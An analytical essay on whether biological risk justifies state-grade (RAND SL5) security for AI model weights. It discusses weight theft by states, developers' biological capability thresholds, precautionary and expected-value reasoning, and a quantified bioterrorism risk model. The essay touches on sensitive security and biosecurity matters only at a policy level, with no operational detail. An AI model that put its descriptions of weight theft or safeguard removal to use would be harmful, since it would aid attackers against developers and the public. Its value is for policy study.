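# Does biological risk justify protecting AI model weights against states? Evidence, costs and benefits

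## What state-grade protection of model weights means, and why biology is offered as a reason for it

State-grade protection of AI model weights is security strong enough to resist theft by the most capable governments. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Setting them through training is very expensive, but anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. Some researchers and policy specialists argue that the weights of the most capable models need this level of protection, partly because a stolen model might help someone cause a pandemic.

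Others doubt that biological risk justifies this protection. Researchers still dispute how much AI models help a would-be attacker, and the protection would cost money and slow research, and might bring government into private laboratories.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave the fullest early account of the problem. It came from a centre at RAND, an American research organisation, that studies biological threats alongside emerging technologies. The report argues for guarding the weights, rather than the training data or the source code, because someone who holds them can skip the expense and work of developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both also took large amounts of data and methods that their developers had refined over years. A thief would still need computers to run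 the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but a capable thief might infer it from the weights.

Stolen weights also cannot be recalled once copies have spread, and the owner may not notice the theft for some time because copying leaves the original in place. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise says that no one can withdraw open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It adds that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to such models.

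While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can limit harmful use in several ways. The model can refuse requests, automated monitors can flag or block conversations, and staff can close accounts. Two recent examples show how much these limits can vary while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and gives Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions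 in a test of risk-related biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%.

A thief who steals the weights gets the model underlying both versions, without the developer's monitoring or account bans. The copy keeps any tendency to refuse requests that was trained into the weights, but the thief can change the model further without anyone outside seeing the attempts. RAND therefore judged abuse of stolen weights "without restrictions or monitoring" to be "eminently feasible". That is plainly right for a state, but a small group would have more trouble because the weights of the largest models take up terabytes and need specialised hardware to run.

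### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and security staff from AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, resources and time. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class, at which a developer should be able to stop most operations by attackers in that class.

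| Level | Attacker | Rough upper limit of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
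| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND presents the classes of attacker as points on a continuum. Its scores for what each class could do are rounded averages of expert opinion, although the researchers also looked for evidence of real use for most methods of attack. The scale is therefore more a set of common terms than a measurement, and a company's claim to have reached a level still needs testing.

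Between SL3 and SL5, the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold and the methods of attack change. Besides breaking in as a criminal syndicate might, a state can recruit or coerce an employee, intercept communications, tamper with equipment before it arrives and shield its operatives from the law. At SL3, a developer can improve security considerably by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and making everyone else work through interfaces that resist copying. This is practical because few tasks require reading the weights in full. At SL5, a developer has to plan for the possibility that a trusted colleague already works for the attacker or that a component inside the data centre is already compromised. RAND concluded that, if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would need much more investment than companies seemed likely to make by default.

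### Uplift and counterfactual risk

Two measures of danger run through the whole dispute, and writers on both sides sometimes slide from one to the other.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, usually the internet. Suppose 100 science students attempt a harmless laboratory exercise using the internet, and 20 succeed. If 30 of another 100 students succeed using both the internet and an AI model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

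Counterfactual risk, or marginal risk, is the risk that a theft adds to what would exist anyway. Suppose a spy steals the model from that exercise when anyone can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The stolen model still gives an uplift of ten points over using the internet alone, but the theft has added almost nothing to the danger. RAND accepts the extreme case, that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

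How dangerous a model appears depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines its lower biological threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, before the present generation of chatbots. A new model can therefore cross the threshold even if rival models already offer the same help. This baseline is sensible for deciding whether a technology has become dangerous, but it doesn't show how much a particular theft would matter in 2026. OpenAI addresses that question separately, in a provision on marginal risk that takes account of other systems on the market.

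### Biological thresholds and the security attached to them

The main American developers each publish a framework that ties stronger safeguards to specified capabilities. Every framework has a threshold for biological weapons, often combined with chemical ones. The frameworks are less specific about which kinds of thieves the accompanying security should stop.

Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it three times since. The policy has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised CB-2. According to the policy wording reproduced in *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for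 catastrophic damage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a shortage of expert talent holds back the development of novel weapons, and a model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace that talent.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, the same way. In November, it also decided not to classify Mythos 5.2 as CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. The complaint has some merit, because CB-2 bears more directly than CB-1 on what a state could gain.

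Anthropic has applied a set of protections called ASL-3 since May 2025. That month, version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders generally. The use of a recruited employee is one of the main differences between an SL5 attack and an SL3 attack, so ASL-3 as then defined was not state-grade security, and Anthropic did not claim that it was.

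Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, and has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These steps should make theft harder, but an announcement by the company cannot establish whether they would defeat a top-priority operation by a leading state.

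OpenAI's framework also has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Infobae reports that OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology.

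At the High level, OpenAI requires layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and independent audits, among other security practices. It describes adversaries only as external or internal, without grading them by resources, and aligns its controls with general industry and government standards. It has no finished list for the Critical level, but undertakes to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. The rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 text.

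In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind was more explicit about which attackers it was considering. It recommended security at about RAND's SL2 for its biological threshold. It reasoned that leaked weights could do great damage, but that the poorly resourced people whom such a model would help most probably could not steal it.

### How a theft by a state could lead to biological harm

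Google DeepMind's reasoning exposes a gap in the simplest argument for state-grade security. Most biological thresholds concern help to amateurs or small groups, while SL5 is meant to defend against the world's strongest intelligence services. A group that needs an AI model to guide it through basic laboratory work will not mount a billion-dollar operation to steal one, and SL3 should already keep it out. Evidence that a model helps novices is therefore a good argument for basic and intermediate security. An argument for SL5 must also explain how a theft by a government would lead to an outbreak that would not otherwise happen. Such a theft could do so in two ways.

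One risk is that the state uses the model in its own weapons programme. A government capable of a theft that only SL5 would stop already employs trained biologists, so help at the level of CB-1 would give it little. Help at the level of CB-2 or Critical might give it more, because even a large programme can lack a particular kind of expert. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced" state programmes, and tied it to safeguards beyond ASL-3. But the states that would gain most from such help may not be the ones that only SL5 would stop. The advantage may also be brief. Mathur cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. If that holds for biology, a single theft would give China a capability that its own companies would reach within about a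 year.

The other route is a later leak or transfer. A government steals the weights and then loses them to a second thief or through a careless official, or gives them to an armed group it supports. The novice then matters again, because the person who ends up with the model may be the one CB-1 describes. More has to go wrong on this route. The weights have to reach someone who wants to cause mass death and has the hardware to run them, and they have to arrive before an open-weight model offers comparable help. Governments also have strong reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves, partly because a pandemic would not spare their own people. But a single leak is enough, and the original developer cannot control how well the thief guards the copy.

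The biological case for SL5 depends on how much uplift a model gives, who would steal the weights, what they would do with them, and how soon similar help would be available without a theft. People weigh these uncertainties differently and have taken five positions on what to do. Those who favor precaution argue that harm on the scale of a pandemic justifies protecting the weights before anyone has proved that models give the feared help. Supporters of an expected-value approach would multiply the probability of each outcome by its harm, and they point out that even a very small chance of millions of deaths can outweigh a large security bill. Critics reply that the costs exceed the added risk, since would-be attackers have other models and sources of knowledge and still face the practical difficulty of laboratory work. Some biosecurity specialists would first fund early detection of outbreaks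 and DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers, because these measures help against an attacker with or without AI. Some advocates of state-grade security combine biology with other reasons for keeping the weights out of foreign hands, such as cyberattacks and military competition.

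## The precautionary case for acting before the evidence is settled

The precautionary principle is the view that serious or irreversible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm likely. It grew out of environmental policy, and governments adopted a mild form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to past cases where officials ignored early warnings and allowed avoidable damage. Some people who want state-grade security for model weights fear a repeat. They expect researchers to keep disputing uplift for some time, and they do not think the security decision can wait that long.

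### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the scale of the possible harm. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a modest chance that a stolen model would help cause one deserves a government's attention. But this premise does not favour any particular measure, and it would support vaccine stockpiles just as well as protecting model weights.

The precautionary case for security rests on the premise that theft is permanent. A company can relax security that proves unnecessary, but adding security after a theft does not undo it. This premise supports the case less than it seems to, because the added risk from a theft fades once open-weight models offer the same help as the stolen model. The irreversible harm would be an outbreak that began before then.

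Protection also takes years to build. If a secure data centre takes three years, someone has to commit to it three years before the danger arrives, when the evidence will be thinner. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American national security depended tomorrow on keeping leading AI systems from hostile states, the country would "still be years away" from managing it. He knew of no facility that could make full use of one and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. He expected attackers to take up new AI tools faster than defenders, who must evaluate and approve a tool before they rely on it.

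The last premise is that proof of uplift may come only after a theft. The weights exist as soon as training ends, while a careful trial with human participants takes months. A thief can also keep modifying the model for years, so a model that looked harmless in its developer's tests might become more helpful later. Most of the argument rests on this premise, because without it the natural response to disputed evidence would be to gather more before spending money on protection.

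None of these premises shows that a leading state would steal the weights or that an outbreak would follow. People who make the precautionary case usually argue that both links are plausible enough, and the possible harm large enough, that a lack of proof should not rule out protecting the weights. How much protection this justifies depends on which form of the precautionary principle they hold.

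### Three versions of the principle

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration puts it in roughly those terms and applies it to "cost-effective" measures against serious or irreversible damage. Here it means that a company or government may not reject SL5 merely because researchers disagree about uplift. That is a fair rule against people who demand certainty to put off a decision, but it requires little else. A company that weighed the uncertain evidence and settled on SL3 would have complied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists redundancy among the main objections to precautionary principles, and the objection has some merit against the weak version, since anyone who weighs probabilities against harms is already acting under uncertainty.

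In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argued that when regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay now to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, he argued, they should also take special precautions against it, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses. For model weights, Sunstein's principle would support paying now for designs, trained staff and a pilot facility. It would also support more protection than a routine calculation would justify, although it does not specify how much more.

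His other reason is the distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, and what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. Some writers recommend maximin under Knightian uncertainty, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome may be.

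Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to choose B. If the chance of the bullet were only one in ten million, A might be better, but someone following maximin would still choose B.

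Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable only when the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. A pandemic plainly meets the third condition. The first is more doubtful because forecasters do offer probabilities, though these may be unreliable. The second is the main difficulty because it depends on what better security would sacrifice. A government might care little about money and some inconvenience when a pandemic is at stake, but it should care a good deal if better security slows medical research across a whole industry.

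Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it clearly favours SL5 only if SL5 removes the worst outcome altogether. On that assumption, maximin looks like the version most favourable to SL5, and even seems to imply that nobody should train a model worth stealing while no facility meets that standard. But SL5 may not remove the worst outcome. RAND defined it as a level that should stop most top-priority state operations. Even if the weights were secure, an attacker might still cause the same pandemic using an open-weight model, or without AI. SL5 would then make the worst case less likely, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account, so it would rank strong and weak security equally.

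*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. It allows exceptions, including cases where the worst outcome is very bad and "not improbable". In those cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precaution, so the rule adds little.

### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before, without having decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why. The threshold for requiring ASL-3 was close to today's CB-1, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under its baseline protections because that model was far enough below the threshold.

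Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stood in for parts of weapons work, and its behaviour worried expert testers more. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that a novice could use Opus 4 to make a weapon, although this evidence did not prove that one could.

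That was enough under Anthropic's policy. The company explained that it must apply the higher standard both when a model reaches a threshold and when it has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one. The burden is therefore on Anthropic to show that a model is safe. The company also expected its first attempt at the protections to have faults and wanted to find them before the protections became necessary. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared Opus 4.

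Some of the new measures governed how people could use the model. Automated classifiers scanned users' messages and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful material, at first only material about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate work.

Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who wanted access to them now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. The least conventional control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights of a large model take up so much space that, under a low limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch. Anthropic described this control as preliminary. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or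 closely related tasks.

Anthropic was much less precautionary about who might steal the model than about what it could do. The company designed these controls mainly against attackers outside governments, such as criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. They also covered state-sponsored hackers who used broad, untargeted methods, but not state programmes that singled out Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic's reason, given in the policy, was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these excluded attackers' ability to do harm. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a state would use Opus 4 in its own weapons programme, but it does not address the risk that the model would later leak from the state to a group it could help.

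In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

A weakness of the "cannot rule out" standard is that the result depends on the tests as well as the model. A company with poor tests can rule out very little. Even good tests stop providing reassurance once models answer nearly every question correctly, and Anthropic acknowledged that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. The standard is therefore easier to trigger than to reverse. Anthropic has kept ASL-3 in place since 2025, but that alone does not show excessive caution, because the company has also released more capable models.

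A false alarm was tolerable for ASL-3. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some harmless questions, and security-conscious companies already used many of the other controls. Using the same trigger for SL5 would commit a developer to a far larger expense without stronger evidence.

### Paying now for the ability to act later

A developer or government can reduce that expense by preparing SL5 without deploying it. Nevo recommends this, though he argues more from the economic and military importance of AI than from biological risk. He wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, even if nobody deploys all of them at once. His proposal includes small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train large ones from scratch. In an emergency, they would also house a model that turned out, after training, to need exceptional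 protection.

An example with invented numbers shows why preparing now can be better than building at once or waiting. Suppose researchers will know in three years whether the theft of a leading model adds serious biological risk, and there is a 10% chance that the answer is yes. Full SL5 costs $20 billion and takes three years to build, so a government that starts now will finish in time. If it waits and the answer is yes, thefts during construction will cause an expected $100 billion of harm. Alternatively, it can spend $2 billion now on designs, staff and a pilot facility. If the answer is yes, it will still have to pay the $20 billion, but protection will be in place sooner and the expected harm will be $10 billion.

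| Choice | Cost now | Further cost after a bad answer | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build SL5 now | $20 billion | None | $20 billion |
| Prepare, then decide | $2 billion | $20 billion to build, $10 billion in harm | $2 billion + 10% × $30 billion = $5 billion |
| Wait, then decide | None | $20 billion to build, $100 billion in harm | 10% × $120 billion = $12 billion |

Preparation saves $7 billion compared with waiting, net of its own cost. This saving is the option value, the value of being able to act after learning more. With these figures, preparation is the cheapest choice if the chance of a bad answer is between about 2% and 60%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree to prepare.

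This calculation depends on the answer arriving before the theft, but a central concern of the precautionary case is that it may not. If a bad answer always came too late, preparation would prevent no harm and would add $2 billion to the cost of waiting, for a total of $14 billion. Building at once would then be cheaper than waiting if the chance of a bad answer exceeded about 17%. The risk of late proof is therefore a reason to build now or to act on evidence short of proof, and it weakens the case for preparing and then waiting for an answer.

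A government could keep the benefit of preparation by acting on an earlier, weaker signal, such as a developer's inability to rule out the danger, but this would produce false alarms. If the signal appeared in time in every dangerous case and also in 30% of the harmless ones, the expected cost would be $10.4 billion, still less than the cost of waiting. If it appeared in half the harmless cases, the expected cost would rise to $14 billion. The value of this option therefore depends heavily on how well the signal separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

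No government has figures as precise as these. Sunstein notes that American regulatory guidance in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has its own costs. He points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes those costs hard to calculate.

### The risk-risk objection

Sunstein is also a leading critic of the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that this version "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids unproven risks would forbid every option. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener had made a related argument in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), that regulators should weigh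 the danger a measure targets against the "countervailing" dangers it creates, and state-grade security could create several of these.

SL5 security might delay new medicines, because the knowledge that makes a model worrying in biology also makes it useful for designing vaccines and treatments. Fewer people could probably work directly with the weights, and only on isolated networks. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to confine weights to such networks. The training delay that Mathur reported at Anthropic suggests that this is a practical concern. Patients who died because a drug came late would not be counted among the security's drawbacks. The delay could also slow defences against pandemics, which would increase the harm that the security was supposed to prevent.

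Strict security might also let a less careful rival take the lead. Nevo accepts that a company puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it invests heavily in security when its rivals do not. If it fell behind, the most capable model might belong to a company with weaker protection, and a state could steal that one. Graham and Wiener called this a risk offset, meaning that the original danger returns in the same form. The argument applies less clearly to rivalry between countries, because slower American development might help a foreign competitor, but so would a theft, and preventing thefts is one way to preserve a lead.

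The concentration of power is harder to estimate. Strict security restricts the most capable systems to a small, vetted group and makes it harder for outside researchers to examine them. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale secure data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them. That might be a sound way to stop spies, but it would give officials physical control over technology that they could misuse.

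A critic could also use the precautionary argument against building SL5 facilities. Government control of the most capable AI systems could lead to catastrophic abuse, and proof of abuse might come only after the government had the facilities. By then, the power might be very difficult to take back, and safeguards against its misuse might take years to build. A strong precautionary principle would therefore support both building the facilities and not building them. Applying it only to theft requires a choice between the dangers that the principle itself does not justify.

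### Replies to the objection

Defenders of precaution can answer that a company can reverse a burdensome access rule next month but cannot retrieve stolen weights. This comparison needs care because, as Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility*, every loss is irreversible in some sense, since time only moves forward. The word "irreversibility" may refer to the value of staying flexible or to losses that are distinctive or even unique in kind.

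If flexibility matters most, the reply succeeds for access rules and limits on outgoing data, which a developer can easily loosen. It is less convincing for a government-owned data centre, because the money has already been spent and the officials who run the facility may resist giving it up. If the permanence of the loss matters most, the reply is weaker still, because a death caused by a delayed treatment is as permanent as a death in a pandemic.

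Another reply is to prefer measures that keep choices open, such as designs and pilot facilities. This answers much of the objection, because these measures do not by themselves take a model away from medical researchers or give the government control of it. Nevo says that developing the ability to protect weights does not in itself slow AI progress. That is broadly persuasive, though security engineers who work on this ability have less time for today's defences.

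AI companies might not adopt the security tools even once they are ready. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a theft could cause and that competition discourages them from spending on security unless their rivals do too. Both problems would remain after the tools were developed. He leaves open whether governments should require companies to adopt the tools, reward them for doing so or leave the choice to them. If companies could decline, the country might pay for tools that no company would use in time.

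Gardiner offers a different defence. As Sunstein reports it, Gardiner would apply the worst-case rule only to outcomes that are in some sense "realistic", so that regulators could disregard fanciful threats. This threshold keeps the principle from forbidding everything because of vivid but implausible stories, but it does not settle whether to protect model weights against states. A state theft followed by a leak is realistic, but so are the dangers on the other side, which include slower medical research, a careless rival and an abuse of government power. To settle the question, the threshold would have to admit one side's dangers and exclude the other's, and nobody could justify that without some view of how likely each danger is.

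Sunstein describes break-even analysis, a way to act without precise probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. Some inexpensive protections for model weights may pass this test, since they also guard against ordinary criminals and commercial spies. Full SL5 does not pass it on biological grounds alone, because its cost is large and the biological benefit of stopping a theft could be close to zero if open-weight models already gave comparable help. The benefit could also be enormous if SL5 prevented a pandemic, but to choose SL5 for that reason, a government needs at least a rough judgement of how likely that is.

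## The expected-value case and how it is calculated

Supporters of an expected-value approach try to estimate how likely a disaster is, which a precautionary principle leaves out. If better security removed a 1% chance of an epidemic that would kill two million people, it would save 20,000 lives in expectation, and a government could compare that number with the cost of the security. The method does not require proof that a disaster will happen. It also gives no extra weight to an outcome for being frightening, so preventing a terrible outcome may not justify even an ordinary expense if the probability is small enough.

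The probability is hard to estimate because analysts have no past cases to count: no act of terrorism has yet caused an epidemic. They instead break the catastrophe into factors on which some evidence exists, such as how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how often they would succeed, whether the disease would spread and how many people it would kill.

### Multiplying the stages

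Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the general form of the calculation. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this once with AI and once without it, subtract, and add up the routes:

Added harm = sum over routes of (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

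When an attacker has to complete several stages in order, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, where each probability assumes the attacker has completed all the earlier stages. If an attacker can try two independent methods with chances p and q of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Because these probabilities are multiplied, help with an easy stage adds little. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of finding the necessary information and, having found it, a 2% chance of completing the physical work. The overall chance is 1.6%. A model that supplied the information perfectly would raise it only to 2%, while one that raised the chance of completing the physical work to 10% would raise it to 8%. If laboratory work is the bottleneck, a model's knowledge of biology matters much less than its ability to coach someone through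 practical problems. AI could also increase the danger by encouraging more people to try, which would raise N even if P stayed the same.

Anterola and colleagues developed this method in most detail for cyberattacks. Their starting estimate, based on victim surveys and records of security spending, is roughly $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. When they applied the same method to biology, they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

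The calculation also multiplies the added harm by a factor for how people get access to the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more because users can remove the safeguards. A stolen copy would need its own factor, because it lacks the developer's safeguards but may reach far fewer people than an open-weight model.

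### Righetti's model, factor by factor

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quantifies one biological route. His model covers "lone wolf" attackers, defined as individuals or groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic, in this model, is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances.

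The table shows his main estimates for three groups of people. Where two figures appear, the second applies if AI passes the capability thresholds described below.

| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
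| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

To estimate the number of people, Righetti scaled American degree statistics up to the world and left out people who could not afford the equipment. He considers this estimate one of the better-supported parts of the model.

**Laboratory success.** The experts he interviewed disagreed sharply about who could do the laboratory work. Some thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Much depends on how long people persist. He used terrorist case histories and a survey, with a rough check against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships, to estimate that about a third of those who put in one month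 would last three months, and 8% would last a year. Yet the survey answers implied that people who kept going for at least a year would account for 63% of the successes among science graduates. To raise the average success rate by much, AI would therefore have to help the much larger number who give up sooner.

**Practical obstacles.** A person who can do the work in a well-run laboratory may still fail to obtain materials, set up a workplace or avoid the police. Anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than average, and Righetti adjusted for this. Without such an adjustment, multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to make the final probability too low.

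The estimate of **willingness to try** is the weakest. Case histories of people who sought biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science degrees. A comparison with publicly known plots against American presidents suggested about 0.1. Righetti settled on 0.03 for science graduates and gave biologists a rate ten times higher, partly because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. Foiled plots may never become public, so intelligence agencies could probably improve this estimate more than academics could.

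He put the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic at about 20%, whichever group the attacker belonged to. This is roughly the product of a 40% chance that at least one known design could do it, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick the right one, and an 80% chance that it would then spread widely.

**Deaths.** There is plenty of data on how severe natural epidemics are. He used an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on rare, enormous epidemics. In most of the estimates he compared, the average was between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but it dropped to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people.

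In the baseline, 1% of 20 million science graduates could do the laboratory work, and 26% of those would overcome the other obstacles, which leaves 52,000 people. At 0.03 attempts per million people, the annual chance of an attempt from this group is about 0.16%. The same calculation gives 0.59% for biologists and 0.05% for everyone else, so the small group of biologists accounts for about three-quarters of the risk before the effect of AI is included. Multiplying the total for the three groups by the 20% chance of spread gives an annual probability of an epidemic of about 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports.

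### What AI adds in the model

In the main AI scenario, a model passes two tests. In a controlled trial, the share of science graduates who can make a moderately complex virus within three months is ten percentage points higher with the model than without it. A panel of judges also finds that people using the model can produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti asks how much risk would follow if a model passed both tests and nobody added further safeguards. He does not claim that any existing model has passed both.

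His higher scenario adds "virus discovery", in which AI or another tool helps an expert team design a virus that, according to judges, is likely to be comparable to COVID-19. He then raises the chance of spread from 20% to 30% and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

| Result, with 90% range | Baseline | Laboratory and planning help | With virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and overcome the obstacles | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
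| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (3,000 to 984,000) |

The main scenario therefore adds about 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti values these at roughly $100 billion, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per death. With virus discovery, the increase over the baseline is 50,000 deaths a year, or about $440 billion.

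The row for practical obstacles in Righetti's summary table is mislabelled. It lists the figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but in his detailed estimates they are the share who succeed, and he gives biologists the higher figure because they would find the obstacles easier to overcome. The arithmetic supports reading them as success rates. If 65% and 26% are success rates, the point values give about 124,000 able people in the baseline and a 1.1% annual chance of an epidemic in the main AI scenario, reasonably close to his simulated results of 89,000 and 1.05%. If they are failure rates, the point values give about 306,000 people and 2.7%.

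Science graduates account for about a fifth of the baseline risk and about three-fifths of the risk in the main AI scenario. But nearly half of the increase in risk comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would make people without biology PhDs twice as willing to try. If their willingness stayed the same, the annual chance would rise to about 0.7% rather than 1.1%. The assumption is plausible, because people may be more drawn to a method that looks feasible, but trials of laboratory skill cannot test it. Three of the reviewers who produced their own estimates thought a change in willingness was too speculative to include.

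Those reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate prediction. Their combined median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.1% in the baseline (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the main AI scenario (0.1% to 3.3%). Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000), an increase half the size of Righetti's.

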